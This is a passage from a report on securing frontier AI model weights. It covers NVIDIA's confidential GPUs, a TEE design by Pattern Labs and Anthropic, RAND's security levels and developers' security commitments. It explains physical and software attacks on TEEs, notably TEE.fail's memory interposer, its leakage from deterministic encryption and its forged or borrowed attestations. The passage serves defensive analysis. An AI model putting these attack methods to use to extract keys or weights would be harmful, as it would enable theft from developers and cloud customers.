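The GPU itself is also hard for outsiders to check. NVIDIA publishes part of its driver code, but most of the confidential computing system remains closed, so Gu and colleagues had to intercept messages between components and compare them with patents. A talk by NVIDIA staff attributed attestation to one security processor on the chip, while the patents attributed it to another, and the researchers could not establish which was right. The difference does not affect security, because both processors are inside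 the trusted boundary. But RAND wanted auditors to examine the source code behind the hardware, and these researchers did not have that access.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts its own memory

Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM, partly because NVIDIA uses the word "encrypt" loosely. In its FAQ, NVIDIA says confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution". The white paper also has a sentence about keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which a reader could easily take to mean that the HBM holds encrypted data.

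The technical description in the same white paper counts against this view. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the encryption engines as being on the paths into and out of the GPU. Their list of basic physical attacks covers devices that tap the link to the host or the host's DDR memory, but it does not mention the GPU's own HBM.

Gu and colleagues state explicitly that code and data on Hopper must be unencrypted in memory while the GPU is running. The white paper covers both Hopper and Blackwell and describes two changes to encryption on Blackwell, one on the links between GPUs and one on the link to the host. Encrypting HBM would be a larger advance than either, so NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise it. Blackwell's HBM is therefore best treated as unencrypted, but protected by a firewall that blocks the host and other GPUs.

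The firewall protects against software attacks, but not against someone who reads data directly from the memory's wiring. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because the HBM is in the same package as the cores.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

| | Hopper | Blackwell, in servers of up to eight GPUs | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the host | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer or on the link itself | Encrypted |
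| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted among up to eight GPUs | Encrypted among 72 GPUs |
| HBM | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Protected, but NVIDIA does not specify encryption |
| Host TEE | Required, from Intel or AMD | Required, from Intel or AMD | Provided by NVIDIA's own Vera processor |
| Attacks the maker excludes | Sophisticated physical attacks, denial of service | Sophisticated physical attacks, denial of service | Not specified |

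When NVIDIA released Hopper's eight-GPU mode, it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. It extended attestation to the four switches that connect the GPUs, so a customer can verify that the switches are genuine and correctly configured, but attestation would not stop someone from tapping the connection.

Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs have about 2.3 TB of HBM in total, enough to run the 1 TB model in RAND's example with room for working data. A developer would have to spread a 5 TB model over several Blackwell servers, exceeding the eight GPUs that one virtual machine can protect. The same model would fit in a single rack of the newer Vera Rubin generation, which has about 20.7 TB of HBM.

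Vera Rubin also replaces the host processor. A comparison by NVIDIA shows that Vera supports confidential computing and that Grace, the processor in its earlier racks, does not. Many of the largest AI deployments run on racks that combine Grace with 72 Blackwell GPUs. Their operators could not run the usual confidential virtual machine on the host, which the owner of an eight-GPU server with an Intel or AMD processor can do.

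In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced a product for these racks called Confidential Bare Metal. According to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies and manage the entire software stack themselves. NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to the Grace Blackwell racks at the same time. Google Cloud is adding support on its machines with these racks, and CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and others also support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

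The new product suits developers who distrust the owner of the infrastructure they rent. In its documentation, NVIDIA places that owner outside the trust boundary but states that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". A Grace rack probably has to work this way because Grace has no TEE. The product aimed most directly at frontier developers therefore gives their own administrators more power over the weights than a confidential virtual machine would, although the no-access rule requires reducing that power.

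Support also depends on the exact combination of parts. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* tells administrators to confirm that NVIDIA has validated their GPU and host processor together, and it separates single-GPU from multi-GPU modes. A data centre full of Blackwell GPUs may therefore be unable to run all of them in the mode a sales page describes.

### Whether customers have Vera Rubin's protection yet

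NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat described it as the first rack to offer confidential computing across host processors, GPUs and NVLink together. The first deliveries, to Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026, were servers with Vera processors, not Rubin racks.

Customers have since begun to use the racks. Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) reports that Cognition, which makes the AI software engineer Devin, started up a Vera Rubin cluster at the cloud company CoreWeave in early September and measured up to 4.8 times the throughput of an older Grace Blackwell rack. Google Cloud plans to make its version generally available in Europe in November, according to ServerNews' Russian news report *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026).

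The rack-wide protection is harder to confirm. Cognition's published results concern speed, and a customer can run a rack without switching on confidential mode. The Rubin systems that 新浪网 lists as newly supported in October are the eight-GPU NVL8 models, not the 72-GPU rack. The HGX version of the NVL8 uses Intel- or AMD-type processors. As of December 2026, customers have the racks, but the announcements do not show that any customer runs one as a single protected domain. Claims about what 72 encrypted GPUs can do are still based on NVIDIA's specifications.

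### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

A protected GPU is only one part of a service that protects weights. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic described the rest in June 2025. They show how a developer could combine existing technology and which design choices determine who can still reach the weights. They do not claim that current products are good enough for SL5.

On each server, ordinary programs outside the TEE fetch the encrypted weights and forward messages. A program inside the TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model, and it can communicate only through one fixed channel to the host. This program is not secret, so it must not contain any keys or model details that someone could recover by reverse-engineering it. It is a general loader that can serve many models, so the developer seldom has to change it and auditors have fewer versions to inspect.

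There are two routes for adding an accelerator to this arrangement. On the native route, the accelerator has its own TEE and ideally obtains the key to the weights by itself, as described earlier. NVIDIA's virtual machines use a weaker version of this route that adds the host's TEE to the trusted computing base.

The bridge route is for accelerators without confidential features. The host's hardware lets only its TEE reach the accelerator, for example by allowing only certain processor cores to communicate with it. Alternatively, the designer treats the whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this route is "not airtight", because the weights travel from the host to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator would still need a way to isolate its memory and switch off debugging.

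#### Where the key lives

The strength of the design depends heavily on the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

- In the developer's account at the cloud company. This is the most convenient choice, and some cloud services can check attestations automatically. But anyone who takes over the account's administrator can change the rules and authorise themselves to decrypt the weights.
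- On a machine that the developer owns. A hijacked cloud account can no longer change the rules, but the developer must build a secure key service and protect its connection to the cloud.
- Inside the TEE that runs the model. The TEE generates the key, which never leaves it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's rules for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the TEE. Such a service is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. A designer can keep the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down, but if that TEE loses power and no other TEE holds the key, every copy of the weights encrypted with it becomes useless. A developer would therefore want several such TEEs in different buildings, which would give attackers more targets.

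For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. An attacker who got in at any other time could not request the key. They also want the service to log every decryption, so that the developer can trace improper ones.

#### Preparing the model and the program

Normally, a developer finishes training, encrypts the weights and uploads the file, but keeps the unencrypted original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to avoid keeping it. The developer can train on hardened servers, load the model into the protected system and immediately destroy the original. Or it can train inside a TEE and prepare the model there, so that no unencrypted copy ever exists outside it.

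Destroying the weights is easier with today's equipment, but people can still copy them first. Training inside a TEE avoids this. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover how to design such a TEE or secure the links between accelerators. The no-access rule depends most on this part of the design, because a large training run needs thousands of linked accelerators, yet it is the least developed part.

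Everyone who depends on the program inside the TEE must be able to inspect its source code. They also need assurance that the running program matches that code, since an attacker who controlled the build system could add a hidden function that reveals the weights. The surest way to check is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code independently and gets an identical file. Without one, analysts can compare the finished file with the source, or an outside body can vouch for the file.

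*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere plans to open the full software stack behind its confidential inference service. Independent auditors could then check that it does not log, export or leak customers' data. Cohere wants to protect prompts and answers from itself, but the same method of inspection would work for weights.

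### Google, Amazon and AMD

NVIDIA makes only some of the accelerators that frontier developers use. In the newsletter essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic also trains and runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and that OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom. elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them. A developer could run its best model on well-protected Blackwell GPUs and still have the weights stolen from another part of its fleet.

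According to an essay elsiejang1 wrote after November 2025, TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator itself. Google had named TPUs with confidential computing as the hardware for its own level 4 at least a year and a half earlier.

Google does run a confidential service on TPUs. Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, lets phones send private data to Gemini models in Google's data centres. Google promises that nobody but the user can see the data, not even its own staff. The TPUs run in what Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves, and TEEs on AMD host processors protect other parts of the service. If elsiejang1 is right about the chips, the protection probably comes from the servers and software around the TPU, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's bridge route.

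Between April and September 2025, NCC Group, a British security company hired by Google, reviewed the system's architecture and parts of its implementation, including the relay that hides users' internet addresses. It found that the timing of messages through this relay could identify a user under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the pattern. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation system that an attacker could use to disrupt the service or attack its protocols, and Google began fixing them.

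NCC Group concluded overall that Private AI Compute protected users well against malicious insiders, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose their data. That comes close to the one-person rule but falls short of the one-organisation rule. The conclusion also concerns users' data rather than model weights. Google trained the Gemini models and owns their weights, and Private AI Compute does not aim to keep them from Google.

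For Amazon's Trainium, the best-documented protection also comes from the system around the chip. Amazon's servers use Nitro, a hardware and software system designed to keep Amazon's own operators out of customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's service terms promise this protection and that an outside reviewer has checked it. Nitro can keep Amazon's staff away from a customer's weights without any TEE on Trainium, but that does not by itself keep out the customer's own administrators.

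AMD makes both host processors and accelerators, which causes some confusion. Its SEV technology creates TEEs on its host processors, including many that sit next to NVIDIA GPUs, but this doesn't show whether AMD's accelerators can protect their own memory. Of the four makers, only NVIDIA has clearly documented a TEE on the accelerator itself. A developer that uses Trainium or AMD accelerators has little reason to assume they have one until the maker documents it as clearly.

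### Which of the three rules each system would meet

If each system works as its designers intend and nobody attacks it physically, whether it satisfies a rule depends mostly on who controls the key and who can change the list of approved programs. The table covers only the copy of the weights inside each system, except for Private AI Compute, where it covers users' data.

| System | One-person rule | One-organisation rule | No-access rule |
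|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine or container on Hopper, Blackwell or Vera Rubin | If keys and program changes need joint approval | If another organisation must also approve | No |
| Confidential Bare Metal | If the developer restricts its own administrators | No | No |
| TPU, Trainium or AMD accelerator behind a host TEE | If keys and program changes need joint approval | If another organisation must also approve | No |
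| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with an outside key service | If keys and program changes need joint approval | If another organisation must also approve | No |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with training and the key service inside TEEs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody can approve a program that releases the weights |
| Google's Private AI Compute (users' data) | Yes | No | No |

Products on sale can therefore support the one-person rule, and a developer that shares control of its keys with another company can meet the one-organisation rule for the copy in the cloud. Newer chips do not change this, because although Vera Rubin protects more GPUs at once than Blackwell, a developer that holds the key can decrypt its weights on either.

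Buying current accelerators is not enough to enforce the no-access rule. A developer would also have to leave no other copy of the weights and give up the power to approve a program that outputs them. Without that power, it would lose the usual ways of recovering from mistakes. If it found a bug in the approved program, it could not load the weights into a corrected version unless the system already had a safe update procedure, and whoever controlled that procedure might be able to use it to release the weights.

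## The view that it cannot hold against a leading state or costs more than it is worth

People who want new chips and people who sell the current ones both assume that strong protection for weights is achievable and worth having. Some security experts doubt that any defence can hold against the most capable states. Others think a defence might hold, but its restrictions would slow a developer's research too much to be worthwhile. Better hardware could answer the second objection by making security less of a burden, but it would do little to persuade someone who expects a state to find a way around any hardware.

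### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details at SL3. For SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 is enough and SL5 would waste money to the view that no system is enough and SL5 would promise security it could not provide. RAND looked for reasonable compromises where the experts disagreed, so its list of SL5 measures is not a consensus.

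Opinions were fairly uniform on ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws, but varied much more on spies, break-ins and tampering with suppliers. Answers were especially mixed on side-channel attacks and large stockpiles of undisclosed software flaws.

Secrecy probably explains part of this. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know about certain tools that states use, or presumed that they could not work. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among another group of experts RAND consulted in 2025. Some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded rooms and similar physical measures were necessary, while most from the intelligence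 community considered them essential against states. The pessimists may therefore know more about the attackers, but outsiders can't check their evidence.

### RAND's scores for state attackers

RAND's experts also estimated how likely 38 types of attack were to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how many attack types received each score for the operations that SL4 and SL5 are supposed to stop.

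| Score | Chance of success | Standard state operations (SL4's attacker) | Top-priority state operations (SL5's attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 80% | 9 types | 20 types |
| 4 | 60–80% | 9 types | 9 types |
| 3 | 40–60% | 11 types | 7 types |
| 2 | 20–40% | 8 types | 2 types |
| 1 | Up to 20% | 1 type | None |

A top-priority operation has a better than 60% chance of succeeding with 29 of the 38 types of attack. All five ways of exploiting people, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate, score 5. Only military takeover and deliberate back doors in the access control system score as low as 2.

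These numbers are weaker evidence against SL5 than they appear, because most of them are for a much less secure target. RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further attacks were needed to take them.

The experts made an exception for attacks on a specific defence, where they assumed that the target had that defence, so those scores are more relevant to SL5. They gave a top state operation a 3 for breaking through the physical security of hardware, which means a 40–60% chance of success, and a 4 for reaching an air-gapped network, which means 60–80%. Both are among SL5's main defences.

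However, no barrier has to stop the attacker alone. RAND's list for SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security. An attacker with an 80% chance of passing each layer would get through all eight about 17% of the time (0.8^8), while one with a 95% chance would do so 66% of the time. Both figures assume that the layers are independent, but one bribed administrator might be able to open several.

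### Whether "state-proof" security exists

In online debates, supporters of "state-proof" security have proposed that an attempt to steal the weights should have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years if it is among China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year. Critics answer that nobody can protect a file that well while it is in use, and that the only sure defence is not to create the model. They add that RAND's measures do not cover standard espionage techniques.

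Past breaches give the critics some support. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. It also warns that its scores may be too low, because states probably have methods unknown to outsiders. States can also reuse tools they have already paid for, so another attack may cost them far less than its full price.

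The usual reply is that SL5 is a weaker standard than "state-proof", because it only has to plausibly stop *most* top-priority operations. Some may still succeed, and one success is enough, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. If five such operations targeted the same developer and each had an independent 80% chance of failing, all five would fail only 33% of the time. If each had a 90% chance of failing, all five would fail 59% of the time.

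Under this reply, SL5 remains viable as a security level, but the weights would not be absolutely inaccessible. The protection could still be valuable, because if a developer stops standard operations, a state has to use one of its few top-priority operations.

The no-access rule would also remove one of the routes to stealing weights that RAND scored as easiest. A state that bribes or blackmails an employee gains much less if no employee can obtain the weights. It would have to recruit someone who controls the hardware or the approved programs, or attack the chips directly.

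The critics' most practical argument is that companies that ask for the highest level of assurance refuse the measures it requires, then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They expect developers to reject full isolation and strict control of suppliers in particular. On this argument, SL5 could fail even if it were technically possible, because nobody would accept its requirements.

### The cost to research

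RAND's experts disagreed most over measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer limited access to the low tens of people. Others considered such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

RAND thinks better software could ease this conflict by letting many researchers run experiments through a narrow interface that makes copying difficult, while only a few people have direct access. But the experts disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some said these limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

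Under SL5, security also takes priority over keeping a service running. If a critical system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. A developer and its customers would therefore have to accept some longer outages.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed less about the facts than about whether strong security was worth its cost for a particular organisation, which depends on how much harm a theft would do. Both those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security was expensive.

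One reason to doubt the benefit is that secrecy may not last. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even perfect protection might preserve a lead of at most a year, and slower research could shorten it. But a year could matter a great deal once models can automate AI research, because a thief could use a stolen model to build better ones.

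### What a thief could take instead

A developer could also pay to secure its model's weights and still lose the knowledge of how to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

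Their study drew on 20 experts through a May 2025 workshop, follow-up interviews and written contributions. It lists 44 types of attack, six of them specific to insights. These include getting a researcher to talk, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most important insights are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

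Protecting insights from top state operations would therefore intrude further into researchers' lives than protecting weights. The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for their two highest levels include:

- strict rules on international travel, and reporting of personal relationships
- compulsory holidays, so that irregularities come to light while someone is away
- no remote work on the most sensitive insights, and living quarters on site
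- separate groups for the most sensitive work, with nobody belonging to more than one

The last measure is especially awkward because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The no-access rule also has no equivalent for ideas, since researchers must know an idea to work on it.

Weights still deserve protection of their own. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen technique is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. This reply is strong when the thief is a criminal group but weaker when it is a leading state, which may be able to train its own model with the stolen techniques. SL5 is designed to stop that kind of attacker, and protecting the weights alone may delay it only for as long as it takes to train that model.

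A vault also does not prevent someone from imitating a model by collecting its answers. RAND estimates that top-priority state operations have a 40–60% chance of making useful progress this way.

### What developers now commit to

Developers' published commitments show how much security they are willing to pay for, which may be less than is technically possible. Google's commitments are the easiest to compare with RAND's security levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach.

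| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's view of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Higher levels are probably not worth the cost to innovation |
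| Manipulate people on a large scale (exploratory) | 2+ | Slower harm and social defences count against costly security |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | Weights matter less when the gains come from a whole system of models and workflows |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | Exceptional security is justified despite substantial costs |

"Security Level 2+" is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Earlier versions of the framework recommended only SL2 for these misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The analysis welcomes the stricter level but criticises the framework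 for still relying on Google's own judgement.

Google's new security levels omit the 2024 sentence about weights that people cannot reach "even non-unilaterally". Level 3 may include measures to prevent unilateral access, and level 4 may add isolation of the weights, but neither rules out joint access. Google's level 4 roughly matched RAND's SL5 in 2024 but corresponds to SL4 in version 3.1, so Google's highest recommendation is now one RAND level below the top of its 2024 scale.

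Google's recommendations follow RAND's security goals but not its lists of specific measures. Google may also accept weaker security if it judges that adequate, for example because similar models are no better protected. It says the recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them. A developer acting alone would pay the full cost of strong security, while a thief could still steal a similar model from a less careful rival.

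Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

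The announcement promises a higher standard than Anthropic had at the time, but the passage about the delay does not specify which attackers that standard should stop. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the passage on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would be weaker evidence of how much research time the company will give up for security.

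Anthropic and OpenAI have also each published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, according to the GovAI analysis. Staff at both companies have helped with the SL5 Task Force's standard, but this does not commit either company to reaching SL5.

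## Whether the hardware withstands an attacker who can touch it

A company that runs a data centre can open any machine in it. Its technicians routinely replace memory modules and whole servers, and the developer whose model runs there cannot see what else they do. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, has the same physical access to its own machines. The one-organisation rule and the no-access rule therefore have to hold against people who can physically handle the chips.

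Guards can keep strangers away from the hardware, but they normally work for its owner, so keeping the owner out as well requires hardware that resists physical attack. In October 2025, researchers showed that the host processors used with most confidential GPUs can be physically attacked by someone with very little money.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a physical attack on a modern TEE costs, whether hobbyists could afford one, and how to defend against it. The researchers, most of them from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, spent under $1,000 on equipment for their attack, also called TEE.fail, using parts from second-hand marketplaces. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

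Their device is an interposer, which sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the traffic between them. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a data centre operator normally has. The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, which use DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The attack worked against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which create the confidential virtual machines that NVIDIA's GPUs rely on. It also worked against SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs.

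These processors encrypt the protected memory, and the researchers did not break the cipher. They exploited the fact that the encryption is deterministic. The method, AES-XTS, computes each encrypted block from a key, the block's address and the data:

encrypted block = E(key, address, data)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. The link between host and GPU avoids this problem because its encryption includes a number that never repeats.

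An attacker can learn a secret by watching encrypted blocks repeat, without decrypting them. Suppose a program that signs messages keeps a table of 16 numbers and picks one according to the next four bits of its secret key. An observer who knows which encrypted block holds which entry learns four bits from each pick, and a full 256-bit key after 64 picks. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key in this general way from a single signing operation.

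That key was the most valuable result because Intel's processors use it to certify the keys that sign attestations. The researchers took it from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any TDX or SGX attestation they liked on a computer with no TEE protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. One of the forged attestations contained nonsensical software fingerprints and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

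On AMD's processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. The feature blocks only software, so a device attached to the wires can still read the encrypted data.

The researchers also extracted a working key directly from a blockchain program inside SGX, without attacking the attestation system. Stronger attestation alone would therefore not stop this kind of attack.

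Two related attacks had become public a few weeks earlier. WireTap used an interposer on older DDR4 memory to extract an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, also for under $1,000. Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that Battering RAM uses an interposer to map several memory addresses to the same physical location and extracts secrets through the overlap.

### How a weak host undermines the GPU

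Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any of the keys that its GPUs use to sign attestations. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, along with a forged one for the host, while the work ran without any TEE protection. They demonstrated this on a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running packaged programs in TDX.

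The GPU's attestation showed that a genuine GPU existed somewhere, but not that it was attached to the machine requesting the secrets. A verifier could require the host's attestation to identify the attached GPU, but an attacker with Intel's key could forge that attestation.

In the key exchange described earlier, a data centre operator with a forged host attestation and a borrowed GPU attestation could receive the key to the weights on an ordinary machine. The operator already stores the encrypted weights, so it could then decrypt the whole model, and the request would look normal in the developer's log.

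Nobody has publicly demonstrated this attack against a frontier developer, and a careful developer could make it harder, for example by releasing keys only to processors on a list. But in a system where the developer holds the key, an operator might use the attack to break the one-organisation rule without the developer's agreement.

TEE.fail did not read weights out of HBM, break the GPU's root of trust or firmware, or decrypt the traffic between host and GPU. Its method suits small secrets that a program handles predictably. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the technique as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. Billions of varied weights are a poor fit for this, but related techniques may still expose them. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted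 memory. However, an attacker who can get the key has little reason to attack the weights directly.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. This design would have withstood TEE.fail much better, because an attacker who breaks the host learns nothing about the weights.

### Newer results on AMD, Blackwell and Rubin

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) shows that an attacker may not have to open the case, because software alone was enough to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor derives its attestation signing key from this secret, so anyone who extracts it could forge attestations, much as in TEE.fail. Milan is an older generation, and a developer can refuse to send keys to those processors.

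Blackwell depends on parts of the host outside the TEE. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measures Blackwell's performance in confidential mode on B300 servers whose host runs the software that manages the switches between GPUs. Customers can check the state of these connections from inside their virtual machine, but the operator still controls them.

Vera Rubin's host processor uses a different type of memory, LPDDR5X, so the TEE.fail device would not fit, but a determined attacker could design another. It matters more whether Vera's memory encryption produces the same ciphertext each time the same data is written to the same address. Intel's older desktop version of SGX avoided this repetition but could protect only 512 MB, and Intel gave up that safeguard to reach 1 TB. According to AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a rack has 54 TB of this memory, or 1.5 TB for each of its 36 processors,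 so NVIDIA's designers faced at least as much pressure to make the same compromise. NVIDIA promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" across the rack, but that promise doesn't specify whether the encryption repeats.

### The memory inside the accelerator

HBM is much harder to reach than a server's main memory. *BOLT* (2025), a proposal for hiding data access patterns on accelerators, points out that main memory connects to the processor through exposed traces on the circuit board. HBM has no slot where an attacker could insert an interposer, so they would have to open the package and probe connections inside it.

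Anyone who managed this would probably find the weights unencrypted, for the reasons given earlier. One paper, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), disagrees and says that Blackwell's B100 introduced HBM encryption, but this could not be tested because no cloud company offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) says that Blackwell does not encrypt HBM, because encryption would slow down every memory access too much.

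No one has published an estimate of what such an attack would cost. Gu and colleagues think it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That judgement is reasonable, but the $170,000 estimate for main memory was also reasonable, and it turned out to be about 170 times too high.

The risk of damage also deters a thief with one stolen GPU far more than an operator with thousands. If, for illustration, a model is spread over four GPUs and one attempt in ten succeeds, the attacker would need about 40 GPUs, ten for each part of the model. That would be a small expense for the state operation that SL5 is meant to stop, which has a budget of up to $1 billion, though the laboratory and its specialists might cost far more than the chips.

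### The makers' answers

Intel and AMD both replied on the day the attack became public, 28 October 2025. Intel acknowledged that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but said such physical attacks remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

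A fix for existing machines may not be possible. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way of repairing a processor after sale. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was "not realistic as of 2026". The Hacker News reported that the researchers recommend software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

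NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with the others. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in an NVIDIA white paper that its confidential computing should stop "basic" physical attacks, among which they counted interposers on DDR memory. They excluded only "sophisticated" attacks, without specifying what separates these from basic ones. But the DDR memory belongs to the host, and NVIDIA leaves its protection to Intel and AMD, which both exclude this attack. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper would expect protection that none of the three companies offers.

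In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the makers' defence. He accepts that the attacks need physical access but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The way people use the products supports his view. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications adopt TEEs precisely so that their users need not trust the operator. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* likewise describes the technology as protection even against malicious insiders, who at a data centre may include technicians.

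The makers have a case. Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's post, argues that TEEs are mainly useful for protecting against malicious software on the same machine and proving what is running. Protecting a whole system from physical attack would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in HSMs. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, calls it a bad idea even to try to remove the host from the trust boundary, because no layer of security has ever been unbreakable. In these remarks, quoted by the Ritual engineer, Glaze says the purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

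This defence works for a product that makes theft harder, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that the operator cannot reach the weights, because Intel and AMD decline to promise that.

### Encrypting memory properly

AES-XTS hides data, but *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure processing inside memory, points out that it provides neither integrity nor freshness. Integrity means the processor can detect altered data, and freshness means it can detect when an old block that was once valid has been put back. A design with both usually stores a counter and a check value for each block of memory. The counter changes with every write and is used in the encryption, so the same data encrypts differently each time. The check value reveals alterations. The processor must also keep a summary of all the counters on the chip, or an attacker could restore an old block together with its old counter.

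All this takes up memory and bandwidth. If a Blackwell Ultra stored an 8-byte check value for every 64 bytes of data, it would need 36 GB on top of its 288 GB of HBM. Reading the check values would increase its memory traffic by up to an eighth, and the counters would add more.

The weights may be easier to protect than other data because they don't change during inference. The chip could use one version number for the whole model instead of a counter for each block. It would need frequently changing counters only for working data, such as the intermediate results of a conversation. The weights are harder to protect during training, which rewrites them constantly.

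*Tessera* (2026) describes a research design for protecting weights in the memory of small edge accelerators, at close to full speed, against attackers who tap the memory's wiring or replay old data. The design is a reason to test the claim that encrypting HBM would add too much overhead, but it doesn't refute that claim, because it is for much smaller devices than a Blackwell GPU.

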